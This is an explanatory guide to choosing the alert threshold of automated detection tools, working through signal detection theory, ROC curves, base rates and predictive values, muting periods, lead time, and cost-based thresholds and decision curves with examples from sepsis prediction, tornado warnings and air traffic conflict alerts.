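# How to Set the Alert Threshold of an Automated Detection Tool That People Respond To

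## What a threshold changes and what it leaves alone

An automated detection tool raises an alert when a case looks like an event that people want to catch, such as a hospital patient about to deteriorate or a car closing too fast on the one in front. Most of these tools compute a score that rises with the strength of the evidence in each case, and raise an alert if the score is at or above a threshold. A nurse or a driver then has to decide how to respond to the alert.

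The score depends on the tool's sensors, data and model, but the people who run the tool can change the threshold without changing the model. Raising the threshold makes the tool stricter, so it produces fewer alerts. Signal detection theory is the standard way to analyse the choice of threshold. Engineers first developed it for radio receivers that had to pick signals out of noise. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* that the same analysis applies to a machine, a person, or the two working together.

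### Four outcomes and the measures that come from them

A hypothetical tool screens 10,000 cases a month, of which 400 are real events. The base rate, the share of cases that are real events, is therefore 4%. At a moderate threshold, the tool alerts on 337 of the events (true alerts) but not on the other 63 (misses). It also alerts on 1,523 of the 9,600 non-events (false alerts) but not on the other 8,077 (correct silences). All the common measures are ratios calculated from these four counts.

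| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of real events that trigger an alert | 337 / 400 = 84% |
| Specificity | Share of non-events for which the tool stays silent | 8,077 / 9,600 = 84% |
| False alert rate | Share of non-events that trigger an alert (1 − specificity) | 1,523 / 9,600 = 16% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of alerts that are true | 337 / 1,860 = 18% |
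| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of silences that are correct | 8,077 / 8,140 = 99% |
| Reliability | Share of all outputs, alerts and silences, that are correct | 8,414 / 10,000 = 84% |

The 84% and the 18% describe the same tool in the same month. They differ because, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, sensitivity and specificity take the outcome as given, while PPV and NPV take the tool's output as given. When the alert sounds, nobody knows the outcome yet, and the person responding has only the output to go on.

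### Where the counts come from

The scores of events and non-events overlap. If they did not, some threshold would separate them perfectly and there would be nothing to choose. In the usual textbook picture both sets of scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread, and the events' curve sits further to the right. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d prime". (Many signal detection texts call d′ "sensitivity", which invites confusion with the measure in the table above.)

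The example tool has a d′ of 2. It is convenient to measure the threshold, c, from the midpoint between the two curves, as Meyer and Kuchar (2020) do in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*. The events' scores then average +1 and the non-events' scores −1, and the two rates are

sensitivity = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alert rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. With c = 0, the threshold lies one standard deviation below the events' average, so 84% of events score above it. It lies one standard deviation above the non-events' average, so 16% of them score above it too. Multiplying by 400 and 9,600 gives the counts. Stricter thresholds give the following.

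| Threshold c | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | Misses | False alerts | Correct silences | PPV | NPV | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 337 | 63 | 1,523 | 8,077 | 18% | 99.2% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 93% | 277 | 123 | 641 | 8,959 | 30% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 98% | 200 | 200 | 218 | 9,382 | 48% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 99% | 123 | 277 | 60 | 9,540 | 67% | 97.2% | 96.6% |

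### Moving along a curve and moving to a better one

Plotting sensitivity against the false alert rate for every possible threshold gives the tool's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The table's four rows are points on one such curve. The curve runs from the bottom left corner of the plot, where the threshold is too high for any case to reach and the tool gives no alerts, to the top right, where every case passes the threshold.

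Between the extremes of alerting on everything and alerting on nothing, a stricter threshold reduces false alerts but increases misses. As the threshold rises, each true alert lost removes fewer false ones. Raising c from 0 to 0.5 removes 882 false alerts and loses 60 true ones, a ratio of about fifteen to one. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 removes 423 and loses 77, between five and six to one. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 removes 158 and loses 77, roughly two to one.

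Moving the threshold does not change d′. Meyer and Kuchar calculate it from any pair of observed rates as d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false alert rate), where z is the inverse of Φ. The top row of the table gives 1 − (−1) = 2, and the bottom row gives −0.5 − (−2.5) = 2. In the terms of Landy's review, *Signal Detection Theory*, discriminability determines the curve and the threshold determines the point on it.

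Moving to a higher curve requires a better tool. A tool with a d′ of 3 could catch the same 337 events with 218 false alerts instead of 1,523. When the example tool is set to raise 218 false alerts, it catches only 200 events.

The formula is therefore a useful check on claims of improvement. If a software update halves the false alerts, comparing d′ before and after can help show whether the tool itself improved, because a stricter threshold alone could have halved them. When events are rare, the counts are small and the measured sensitivity can be exactly 0 or 100%, which makes d′ infinite. Landy describes a common fix, adding half a case to each of the four outcome counts. d′ also assumes that both curves have the same spread. To test this, one can convert the rates at several thresholds to z values and plot them. The points should fall on a straight line with a slope of one. If they do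 not, a d′ computed at one threshold will not hold at another.

Tornado warnings in the United States have undergone both kinds of change. The tool here is a forecasting service, and its threshold is the amount of evidence forecasters want before they issue a warning. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) places each year from 1986 to 2016 on an ROC plot. In the early 1990s the yearly points moved towards a better curve, most likely because a new radar system came into use. In the late 1990s they moved up along a single curve, as they would if forecasters had begun to warn on weaker evidence. In the early 2000s they again moved towards a better curve.

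In 2012 the points moved back down. The share of tornadoes for which a warning came before touchdown fell from 70% in 2011 to 50% in 2016, false alarms also fell, and d′ hardly changed. Brooks and Correia link the shift to calls to reduce false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, especially the one that struck Joplin, Missouri. Their reading is persuasive, but they had to guess the number of non-events, and they assumed that one in ten of the situations forecasters considered was a tornado. A different guess would change the values of d′ but not the direction of movement. The Weather Service also shortened its default warning from 45 to 30 minutes around the same time, which accounts for part of the drop in detection.

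The service has stayed near its stricter setting. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, found that it had met its goal for false alarms in nine of the twelve years after fiscal year 2011 but had missed its goals for detection and lead time in all twelve. They could not establish the cause themselves and relied on Brooks and Correia's explanation. If that explanation is right, this pattern is expected, because raising the threshold to meet the false-alarm goal moves the service further from its detection goal.

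(Forecasters' "false alarm ratio" is the share of warnings that no tornado follows, in other words 1 − PPV. It was about 75% in 2008–2011. The false alert rate on an ROC plot has non-events as its denominator and is usually far smaller.)

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

An ROC curve contains no information about how common the event is, because each of its axes looks at events or non-events separately. PPV mixes the two groups, and so the base rate enters. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, give the formula, which is an application of Bayes' theorem:

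PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

At a base rate of 4%, there are 24 non-events for every event. Raising the false alert rate by one percentage point therefore adds 96 false alerts a month, while raising sensitivity by one point adds 4 true alerts. If half of all cases were events, the example tool at c = 0 would have a PPV of 84% instead of 18%.

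Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, isolate the effect with two artificial datasets. Each contains 100 events, but one has 100 non-events and the other has 1,900. The scores of events and of non-events follow the same distributions in both datasets, so the ROC curves are identical. At a threshold with 68% sensitivity and 96% specificity, 94% of alerts are true in the balanced dataset and about 47% in the other. When a tool tested on a balanced sample is installed where events are rare, the share of alerts that are true will probably fall by a similar amount or more.

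Conversely, a mediocre specificity can be adequate when the base rate is high. Van Calster and colleagues use data on 894 patients to examine ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. At the commonly recommended threshold, it flagged 414 of 434 malignant tumours and 164 of 460 benign ones. Those rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.05, so ADNEX separates its cases about as well as the example tool does. Its specificity is only 64%, yet 72% of its alerts are true because almost half of the patients had a malignant tumour. With the same sensitivity and specificity at a base rate of 4%, the PPV would be 10%.

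When a condition is very rare, even an excellent test produces mostly false positives. Romero-Brufau and colleagues describe an 18-year-old blood donor who received a letter about a reactive HIV test. The test had a sensitivity of almost 100% and a specificity of 99.5%, but only about 2 in 10,000 people like her carried the virus, so the probability that she was infected was around 4%. A small drop in specificity can also reduce the PPV sharply. Hospital patients deteriorate on about 2% of patient-days, and at that rate a fall in specificity from 99% to 96% cuts the PPV from two thirds to one third. Car collisions are rarer still, and Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, concluded that only a small proportion of collision alarms would be true even with sensitive detectors and low false alert rates.

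### Why no single measure picks the threshold

An obvious rule that uses only sensitivity and specificity is to choose the threshold that maximizes their sum. For the example tool, that threshold is c = 0, which produces 1,523 false alerts a month. It would still be c = 0 if events were ten times as common or ten times as rare. Van Calster and colleagues object that the rule treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine.

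Reliability has the opposite fault, since a tool that never alerts is correct in 96% of cases here, more often than the example tool at c = 0, 0.5 or 1. The example tool's reliability peaks at just under 96.7%, at a threshold of about 1.6, where it catches 111 of the 400 events. NPV is no better guide, since it cannot fall below 96% unless the tool does worse than chance.

The area under the ROC curve doesn't help in choosing a threshold either, though developers often report it. It is the probability that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen non-event, so it is the same at every threshold (0.92 for the example tool). Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare two illustrative hospital warning scores. The first has an area of 0.93 and, at a sensitivity of 85%, a PPV of about 11%. The second has an area of 0.88 but catches 70% of events with a PPV of 30%, so staff check about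 three patients for each real event instead of nine. They prefer the second, but that depends on how much checking a caught event is worth, and a hospital with more staff might reasonably prefer the first.

*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) argues that sensitivity and specificity do not inform clinical decisions at all, and that researchers favour them partly because they are easier to measure. This is close to right for a doctor interpreting a single test result, but too strong for someone setting a threshold, because choosing by PPV alone would lead to the strictest threshold in the table, which misses 277 of 400 events. Romero-Brufau and colleagues offer a more workable approach, reporting sensitivity together with PPV or the number of alerts for each threshold that anyone might use.

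The base rate accounts for how rare the event is, which sensitivity and specificity leave out, but it isn't enough to rank the table's four rows. The choice of row also depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alert, whether the people on duty can answer 1,860 alerts a month or only 183, whether the alert comes early enough to be useful, and how people react once they have learned how often the tool is wrong.

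## Defining an event, an alert and an alert that comes in time

In the running example, each of the 10,000 cases gets one score and at most one alert. For many real tools, it isn't obvious what one case is. A hospital model may rescore every patient every 15 minutes, and a collision alarm recalculates the risk continually as two vehicles approach. To fill in the four counts for such a tool, evaluators have to decide what one case is, what makes it an event, how far ahead of the event an alert can come and still count as true, how soon the tool may repeat an alert, and which periods without an alert count as correct. These decisions can change the measures as much as changing the threshold does, so two thresholds are comparable only if the same decisions apply to both.

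### Counting patients or counting predictions

The company Epic supplies its electronic patient records together with a model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Version 2 of the model gives every patient a new risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each hospital sets its own threshold, and Epic recommends 25 for a first evaluation. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied the model at the three hospitals of the Tufts Medicine system near Boston, where it ran without showing staff its scores. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of the 31,951 hospitalisations (3.3%).

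They first counted per patient, as clinical studies usually do. They used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for each patient who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. At a threshold of 25, the sensitivity was 62%, the specificity 87.6% and the PPV 14.5%, which means about six false alerts for every true one. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.86.

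They then counted predictions. For each hour from the second hour after admission, they took the highest score of the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. With the same model, patients and threshold, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

A lower base rate could explain the fall in PPV, since sepsis is less likely to follow a given hour than to occur at some point during a stay. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it fell because the methods select scores differently.

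The gap is sometimes smaller. Tuttle and colleagues cite a validation in four hospital systems with AUCs of 0.82–0.92 per patient and 0.75–0.85 per prediction. Their own averaging may have widened the gap at Tufts. They calculated a separate AUC for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so the average does not reflect whether the model scored patients higher in the first hours, when most of the sepsis began. A single AUC over all predictions would reflect this.

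You cannot rank two tools by results that use different units. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes two versions of a system that predicts deterioration in intensive care. The older version has an AUC of 0.87 per admission, and the newer has 0.816 per five-minute window. Their event rates also differ (12.6% and 4.4%), as do their patients. Boulanger warns that comparing the two AUCs "would be comparing two different measurements".

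### How taking the highest score biases the result

For example, a patient might develop sepsis 30 hours after admission and have a score that passes the threshold at hours 3, 10 and 26. The per-patient count covers only hours 22 to 30, so it includes the alert at hour 26 as one true alert and leaves out the two early false ones. A patient with the same three alerts who never develops sepsis counts as one false alert instead of three.

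Selecting the eight hours before onset also requires knowing when onset came, which nobody at the bedside knows in advance. Sensitivity then covers an eight-hour window and specificity covers a whole stay, so the ROC curve that combines them does not correspond to any decision that staff face. At Tufts, patients without sepsis also stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, which left little time for false alerts.

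Long stays can reverse the bias, because a patient's highest score tends to rise with the number of scores taken. At c = 1, the example tool's false alert rate is 2.3%. If it scored a healthy patient every hour and the scores were independent, the chance of at least one false alert would be 17% over eight hours, 42% over a day and 81% over three days. Real scores are similar from one hour to the next, so the chance would rise more slowly.

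*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) found this reverse bias in 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. The researchers followed patients with sepsis until onset, but followed the others until discharge or for seven days. Using each patient's highest score gave about the same AUC (0.67) as counting every hourly prediction. When the researchers cut off the records of patients without sepsis at times matched to the onset times of those with sepsis, the AUC from highest scores rose by 0.08. Before relying on a per-patient AUC, it is therefore worth checking whether patients with and without the event had about the same number of chances to set off an alert.

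For choosing a threshold, counting both events and alerts is more useful than counting only one of them. Each event counts once, as caught or missed, and every alert that staff would receive counts separately. Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* for a model that predicts emergencies such as cardiac arrest in a children's intensive care unit. They ran the model on two years of past records, covering 60,251 patient-days and 504 events, and plotted the share of events with an alert in the preceding 24 hours against the number of alerts per patient-day. One threshold caught 80% of events with 0.20 alerts per patient-day, or about ten alerts per 12-hour shift in a unit with 100 beds.

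Counting each admission once, however many alerts it produced, staff would have to evaluate 9.3 flagged children to find one with an event. But 0.20 alerts per patient-day over 60,251 patient-days is about 12,000 alerts for about 400 events caught, or roughly 30 alerts per event. Counting by admission also understated the difference between the new model and the unit's older rule-based tool. When both caught 38% of events, the older tool needed 1.6 times as many evaluations per event by admission but produced more than three times as many alerts per patient-day.

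### When muting helps and when it hides the event

If a tool checks a patient's score every 15 minutes, a score that stays above the threshold for six hours would set off 24 alerts. Hospitals therefore often add a muting period after each alert, during which the tool may not alert again on the same patient. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour muting period, the per-prediction AUC dropped from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance.

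They attribute this to early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis and which suppress later alerts that would have been useful. Suppose a patient's score first passes the threshold at 09:00 and sepsis begins at 17:30. The alert comes eight and a half hours ahead, just outside the eight-hour window, so it counts as false. The score passes the threshold again at 14:00, when an alert would give three and a half hours' warning, but the tool cannot send another alert until 17:00, half an hour before sepsis begins.

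Muting looks much better in other studies. Do and colleagues set their model to 80% sensitivity and found that it raised 0.55 alarms an hour for each Berlin patient without sepsis, or about 13 a day. Silencing repeats for four hours cut this to 0.14 an hour. Alarms for patients with sepsis fell by about the same proportion, from 0.74 to 0.18 an hour, so the alarm rate distinguished the two groups no better than before. The rates also don't show whether the silenced alarms included the timely ones. Mehta and colleagues provide stronger evidence for muting, because their model still caught 80% of events with a 12-hour muting period.

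Much of the disagreement depends on two lengths of time. Let W be the number of hours before an event within which an alert counts as true, and M the number of hours the tool is muted after an alert. An alert is too early to count if it comes more than W hours before the event. When the muting ends, more than W − M hours remain in which the tool can alert again. Mehta and colleagues used a W of 24 and an M of 12, which always leaves at least 12 hours. In the Tufts simulation both were eight, so the time left could be close to zero.

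The result also depends on whether the count is by prediction or by event. Suppose the tool correctly alerts six hours before onset and then goes quiet. Each hourly prediction between the alert and onset also falls within eight hours of onset, and if it is counted as a silence, it is a miss, even though staff have already been warned. In a count by event, silence after a true alert is not a miss. Some of the fall to 0.53 may therefore be an artefact of counting by prediction.

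Muting is therefore likely to reduce the burden with little harm when M is well below W and most muted alerts repeat a warning that staff have already received. It is likely to hide events when the first alert is usually false and the useful window is short. Since the threshold determines which alert comes first and starts the muting, people who compare thresholds should simulate the muting period at each one rather than choose a threshold first and add muting afterwards.

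### Which silences count as correct

Air traffic controllers in the United States have a tool called the conflict probe, which predicts up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft will come too close. Aircraft are too close when they are both less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, wanted to know whether the probe was reliable enough for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to show its alerts on controllers' main radar display.

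They used an earlier set of simulations based on recorded traffic from the Washington control centre. Controllers normally resolve conflicts before they happen, so the engineers had changed the timing of the flights to create enough of them. The set included every pair of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other, about 17,000 encounters.

Rein and colleagues calculated reliability in two ways:

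best case = (true alerts + correct silences) / all encounters

worst case = true alerts / (true alerts + misses + false alerts)

The best case was 0.96 and the worst case 0.19, each the highest figure from 30 runs with different settings. The minimum needed to pass, estimated from experiments on people, was about 0.65, so whether the probe passed depended on the formula.

Neither extreme is right. A controller would hardly worry about two aircraft 24 miles apart and 3,000 feet apart in height, so the absence of an alert about them isn't useful information. But the worst case also leaves out the times when the tool gave no alert about pairs that did look risky, and withholding those alerts is part of its purpose. Rein and colleagues concluded that controllers would have to help decide which encounters belong in the test.

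The same problem can change the choice of threshold. If correct silences are left out, reliability in the running example is 18% at c = 0, 27% at 0.5, 32% at 1 and 27% at 1.5. It then peaks at a threshold of about 1 instead of 1.6. Padding the test with easy cases also makes any threshold look better. If the tool screened another 10,000 cases that could not be events and stayed silent on all of them, its reliability at c = 0 would rise from 84% to 92%, and its false alert rate would halve.

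Sensitivity and PPV would not change, because neither includes correct silences. For the conflict probe, the PPV rose from 0.105 with the original settings to 0.198 with the best new ones. False alerts fell from about nine per true alert to four. A controller can judge that improvement without knowing how many harmless pairs were in the test.

### Events that are only partly events

The definition of the event also determines how many alerts look false. Air traffic controllers in Europe have a tool called short-term conflict alert, which some organisations set up mainly to prevent collisions and others also to protect the required distance between aircraft. If two aircraft get closer than that distance but are in no danger of colliding, an alert about them counts as false unless the tool is also meant to protect the distance. According to EUROCONTROL's *Model-based performance evaluation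 of STCA operations* (2010), simulations of the two approaches gave similar alert rates for the most severe encounters, but far fewer alerts in milder encounters when the aim was to prevent collisions.

A sharp limit also treats nearly identical cases as opposites. Two aircraft that pass 4.9 miles apart at the same height are a conflict, and two that pass 5.1 miles apart are not, though a controller would watch both. Parasuraman and colleagues developed fuzzy signal detection theory for such cases. They give each case a degree, s, to which it is an event, from 0 to 1. In their illustration, s is 1 for a collision, 0.90 for aircraft 5 miles apart, 0.87 at 6 miles, 0.50 at 10 miles and 0.09 at about 16 miles. The response also has a degree, r, which is 1 for an ordinary alert and 0 for silence but can lie in between for a graded warning. Each case then spreads over the four outcomes:

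true alert = min(s, r)

miss = max(s − r, 0)

false alert = max(r − s, 0)

correct silence = min(1 − s, 1 − r)

An alert about two aircraft that pass 6 miles apart counts as 0.87 of a true alert and 0.13 of a false one, whereas the ordinary method would record a false alert. Silence about the same pair counts as 0.87 of a miss. The sensitivity is the sum of the true-alert parts of all cases divided by the sum of all the s values. The false alert rate is the sum of the false-alert parts divided by the sum of 1 − s. The usual formula then gives d′ from these two rates.

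Rein and colleagues also report fuzzy results for the conflict probe. The best PPV rose from 0.20 to 0.35 and the best worst-case reliability from 0.19 to 0.33, which suggests that many of the probe's false alerts were for near-conflicts. The best-case reliability rose only from 0.964 to 0.970, because harmless encounters dominate it either way.

The method has two weaknesses. Someone has to choose the function that converts distance into s, and a generous function will turn many false alerts into partly true ones. The method can also underrate a tool that can only alert or stay silent. If s is 0.6, such a tool can do no better than alert, yet 0.4 of the alert counts as false, so a tool assessed on many borderline cases will look worse than one assessed on clear cases. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest a simpler alternative: move the limit that defines the event and repeat the ordinary analysis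 at each position. This is probably the better option for most users. If the preferred threshold stays the same when the limit moves from 5 to 6 or 7 miles, the exact definition matters little.

### Lead time

A correct alert can still come too late to help. In the simulations behind the FAA analysis, an alert counted as a miss if it came less than a set time before the conflict. The probe gave an alert for almost every conflict, so nearly all its recorded misses were late alerts.

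For sepsis, the measured sensitivity also depends on how early an alert must come to count. At Tufts, the score passed 25 before onset in 650 of the 1,049 cases, with a median lead time of two hours. In a quarter of those 650, the lead time was 45 minutes or less. Tuttle and colleagues report that in the other 399 cases the score was above 25 at onset. If that is literally true, counting alerts at the moment of onset would have raised the sensitivity from 62% to 100%. Requiring two hours' notice would have cut it to about 31%.

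A more lenient threshold gives earlier alerts, because a rising score reaches a low threshold before a high one. The evidence is weaker at that point, so more of the alerts are false. Suppose the example tool has its d′ of 2 one hour before an event but a d′ of only 1 six hours before. At c = 1, it catches half the events an hour ahead, with 218 false alerts a month. The same threshold catches only 16% of them six hours ahead. Catching half of them that early requires lowering the threshold to c = 0, which produces 1,523 false alerts a month. Whether the extra five hours are worth about 1,300 more false alerts a month depends on what staff can do with the time.

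Earlier alerts add less work if the evidence builds up slowly. When Mehta and colleagues set their children's model to 80% sensitivity, staff would have to evaluate 1.6 flagged cases per event for two hours' notice and 2.4 for twelve hours' notice. In the replay of whole admissions, the median lead time was about ten hours, which suits the once-a-shift safety meetings where Mehta and colleagues propose to use the alerts.

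Alerts can also come too early. Staff may check a patient ten hours before the event, find nothing wrong and move on. With a longer window, more alerts also count as true just because an event happened to follow. Instead of using a window with a sharp cutoff, evaluators can give each alert partial or full credit depending on its timing. Do and colleagues describe a 2019 competition for sepsis models that rewarded early detection but deducted points for false alarms and for alerts that came very early or late.

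None of these figures measures how far the alert was ahead of the staff. Under the definition used at Tufts, sepsis begins only once someone has ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient's condition has worsened, so a doctor may have suspected infection well before the recorded onset. The scores can also depend on what staff have already noticed. In Boulanger's system, 29 inputs that record only how staff documented and managed a patient reached an AUC of 0.767 on their own, against 0.816 for the full model. Removing them lowered the full model's AUC by only 0.007, so they were not essential, but the 0.767 shows how much of a score's accuracy can come from the actions of people who are already worried. To measure lead time over unaided staff, evaluators need a record of when staff first acted and should count from that moment.

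### Successful alerts and unnecessary alerts

In collision avoidance, an alert is useful only if it comes early enough for the pilot or driver to avoid the collision. An ROC curve doesn't show whether it does, because it counts an alert as correct whether or not the collision still happens. In the 1990s James Kuchar, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed an alternative called the system operating characteristic. The analyst simulates each encounter both with and without the alert and the resulting manoeuvre, then compares the outcomes.

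In *Performance Evaluation of Evasion Maneuvers for Parallel Approach Collision Avoidance*, Winder and Kuchar (2000) distinguish six outcomes. The last column below adds hypothetical counts for 100 encounters that end in an alert or a collision.

| Outcome | Collision without an alert? | Alert? | Collision in the end? | Hypothetical count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct silence | No | No | No | Left out |
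| Miss | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| Unnecessary alert | No | Yes | No | 60 |
| Induced collision | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Collision prevented | Yes | Yes | No | 30 |
| Late alert | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |

A late alert and a miss both end in a collision, so they count equally against the tool. The curve plots two shares of the 100 encounters as the threshold moves. The horizontal axis shows the share with a false alert, which is either an unnecessary alert or an induced collision (one caused by the evasive manoeuvre). That share is 62% here. The vertical axis shows the share that end without a collision, which is 90%. Winder and Kuchar call these successful alerts, although most of them in this example were unnecessary. Correct silences appear on neither axis, so adding harmless encounters to the test cannot improve the result.

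If alerts had no effect, only the encounters that were never dangerous would end safely, and the two shares would be equal. A useless alert therefore lies on the diagonal of the plot. The height above the diagonal equals collisions prevented minus collisions induced, here 30 − 2 = 28 per 100 encounters. Below the diagonal, alerts cause more collisions than they prevent.

Winder and Kuchar applied the method to an experimental NASA system for aircraft landing side by side on runways 2,500 feet apart. The system alerts the pilot if the neighbouring aircraft could come within 550 feet in the next 13 seconds. Lengthening the 13 seconds makes the threshold more lenient, which produces more false alerts and fewer late ones. NASA had chosen the setting for pilots who respond by turning away and climbing. Winder and Kuchar tested what would happen if pilots only climbed, which is easier to fly and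 to teach.

With the same settings and a reaction time of two seconds, about 40 times as many collisions occurred when the simulated pilots only climbed as when they flew the more complex manoeuvre. Changing the settings did not solve this, because the curve for climbing alone was hard to distinguish from having no alerts. An ROC curve for the detector alone would not have shown the difference between the manoeuvres, because the detector was the same in both cases.

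How quickly people respond also matters. In *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles*, Kuchar (1997) used a simplified model of rear-end collisions between cars. He found that uncertainty about drivers' reaction times was the main influence on how well the alerts worked, while the expected sensor errors made little difference. Whether an alert comes in time therefore depends on who receives it. A threshold that gives an attentive driver enough time to brake may give a distracted driver too little.

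## Putting costs on errors and deriving a threshold

Once you have defined what counts as an event and as a timely alert, the threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alert. Suppose that in the running example a miss does as much harm as 12 false alerts.

Consider one case with a risk r of being an event. An alert is an error only if the case is a non-event, so alerting has an expected cost of (1 − r) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alert. Silence is an error only if the case is an event, so it has an expected cost of r × C_miss. Alerting is cheaper when

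r > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, the risk at which acting and not acting are equally good. Here it is 1/13, or 7.7%.

The example tool produces scores rather than risks, so the rule needs translating. Before anyone sees the score, the odds that a case is an event are 1 to 24. By Bayes' theorem, the score multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that score is among events than among non-events. The tool should therefore alert when the likelihood ratio exceeds

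β* = [(1 − base rate) / base rate] × (C_false / C_miss)

In the example, β* is 24 × 1/12 = 2. For two normal curves with the same spread, Meyer and Kuchar give the relation ln β = c × d′, so the best threshold is c = ln β* / d′ = ln 2 / 2 ≈ 0.35. At that threshold, the tool catches about 297 of the 400 events and raises about 855 false alerts a month.

We can check this result against the thresholds tabulated earlier. Lowering c from 1 to 0.5 adds 5.5 false alerts per extra event found, which is worthwhile at a cost ratio of 12. Lowering it again from 0.5 to 0 adds 14.7 per extra event, which is too many. At c = 0.35, finding the next event adds exactly 12 false alerts.

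At this threshold 26% of alerts are true. This is higher than 7.7% because the 7.7% applies only to borderline cases, and most cases that set off an alert score well above the threshold. Staff would see fewer than three false alerts per true one overall, although they accept 12 false alerts to find the last event. Someone who treated 12 as the target for the overall ratio would lower the threshold to about c = −1, where the tool raises some 4,800 false alerts a month.

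### Measuring each cost against the correct response

C_miss is the harm when the tool misses an event minus the harm when it catches the event, so it excludes any harm the event does even when caught. C_false is the harm from a false alert minus the harm from a correct silence.

In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) derive a threshold for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. They estimate that 95% of patients with a missed malignancy die or suffer severe harm, compared with 15% of those whose malignancy doctors detect and treat, so a miss harms an additional 80 in 100 patients. An unnecessary operation on a benign tumour severely harms 5 in 100, and a correct decision not to intervene harms none. The threshold probability of malignancy is therefore 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

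If treatment worked less well, so that 75% of the detected patients still came to severe harm, the cost of a miss would be only 20 and the threshold would rise to 20%. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) makes the same point with a drug that prevents heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug prevents 10% of heart attacks, it is worth giving to patients whose risk of a heart attack is 10% or more. If it prevents 20% of them, the threshold falls to 5%.

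The cost of a miss depends on what people can do after an alert. If alerts come too late for a response to change anything, a miss costs no more than a true alert, so no threshold is worth using. The cost of a false alert includes the time people spend on it. Accounting for a fixed limit on staff time, or for the harm done when people stop responding to alerts, takes further steps.

### Net benefit and decision curves

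*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two threshold probabilities for doctors, one for deciding whether to test a patient and one for deciding whether to treat without testing. In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin used this idea to evaluate prediction models. They reasoned that the risk at which a patient would choose treatment depends on how they weigh a false positive against a false negative, so it can also be used to weight a model's errors.

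The result is the net benefit, where t is the threshold probability:

net benefit = true alerts / cases − (false alerts / cases) × t / (1 − t)

At t = 7.7%, the factor t / (1 − t) is 1/12, so twelve false alerts cancel the benefit of one true alert. With c = 0.35, the example tool has a net benefit of (297 − 855/12) / 10,000, or 0.0226, the same as a tool that finds 226 events a month with no false alerts. At the same cost ratio, the equivalent number of events is 210 with c = 0 and 182 with c = 1.

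A decision curve shows a tool's net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities, alongside the net benefit of alerting on every case and of alerting on none. The table gives points on the curve for the example tool, per 10,000 cases. In each row, the tool uses the best threshold for that row's cost ratio.

| Threshold probability | False alerts equal to one miss | Tool | Alert on every case | Alert on no case |
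|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 345 | 303 | 0 |
| 4% | 24 | 273 | 0 | 0 |
| 7.7% | 12 | 226 | −400 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 147 | −2,000 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 65 | −9,200 | 0 |

If people would accept 99 false alerts to find one event, a threshold probability of 1%, checking everyone is nearly as good as using the tool. The benefits and harms of checking everyone are equal when the threshold probability equals the base rate. At higher thresholds, checking everyone does more harm than good.

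A model can do worse than the simple strategies over part of the range of thresholds. Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts aggressive prostate cancer in men with a raised blood marker, 10% of whom have it. At a threshold probability of 10%, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing a cancer. Below 2 or 3%, giving every man a biopsy is slightly better than using the model. They consider such low thresholds implausible for prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, but plausible for a skin biopsy.

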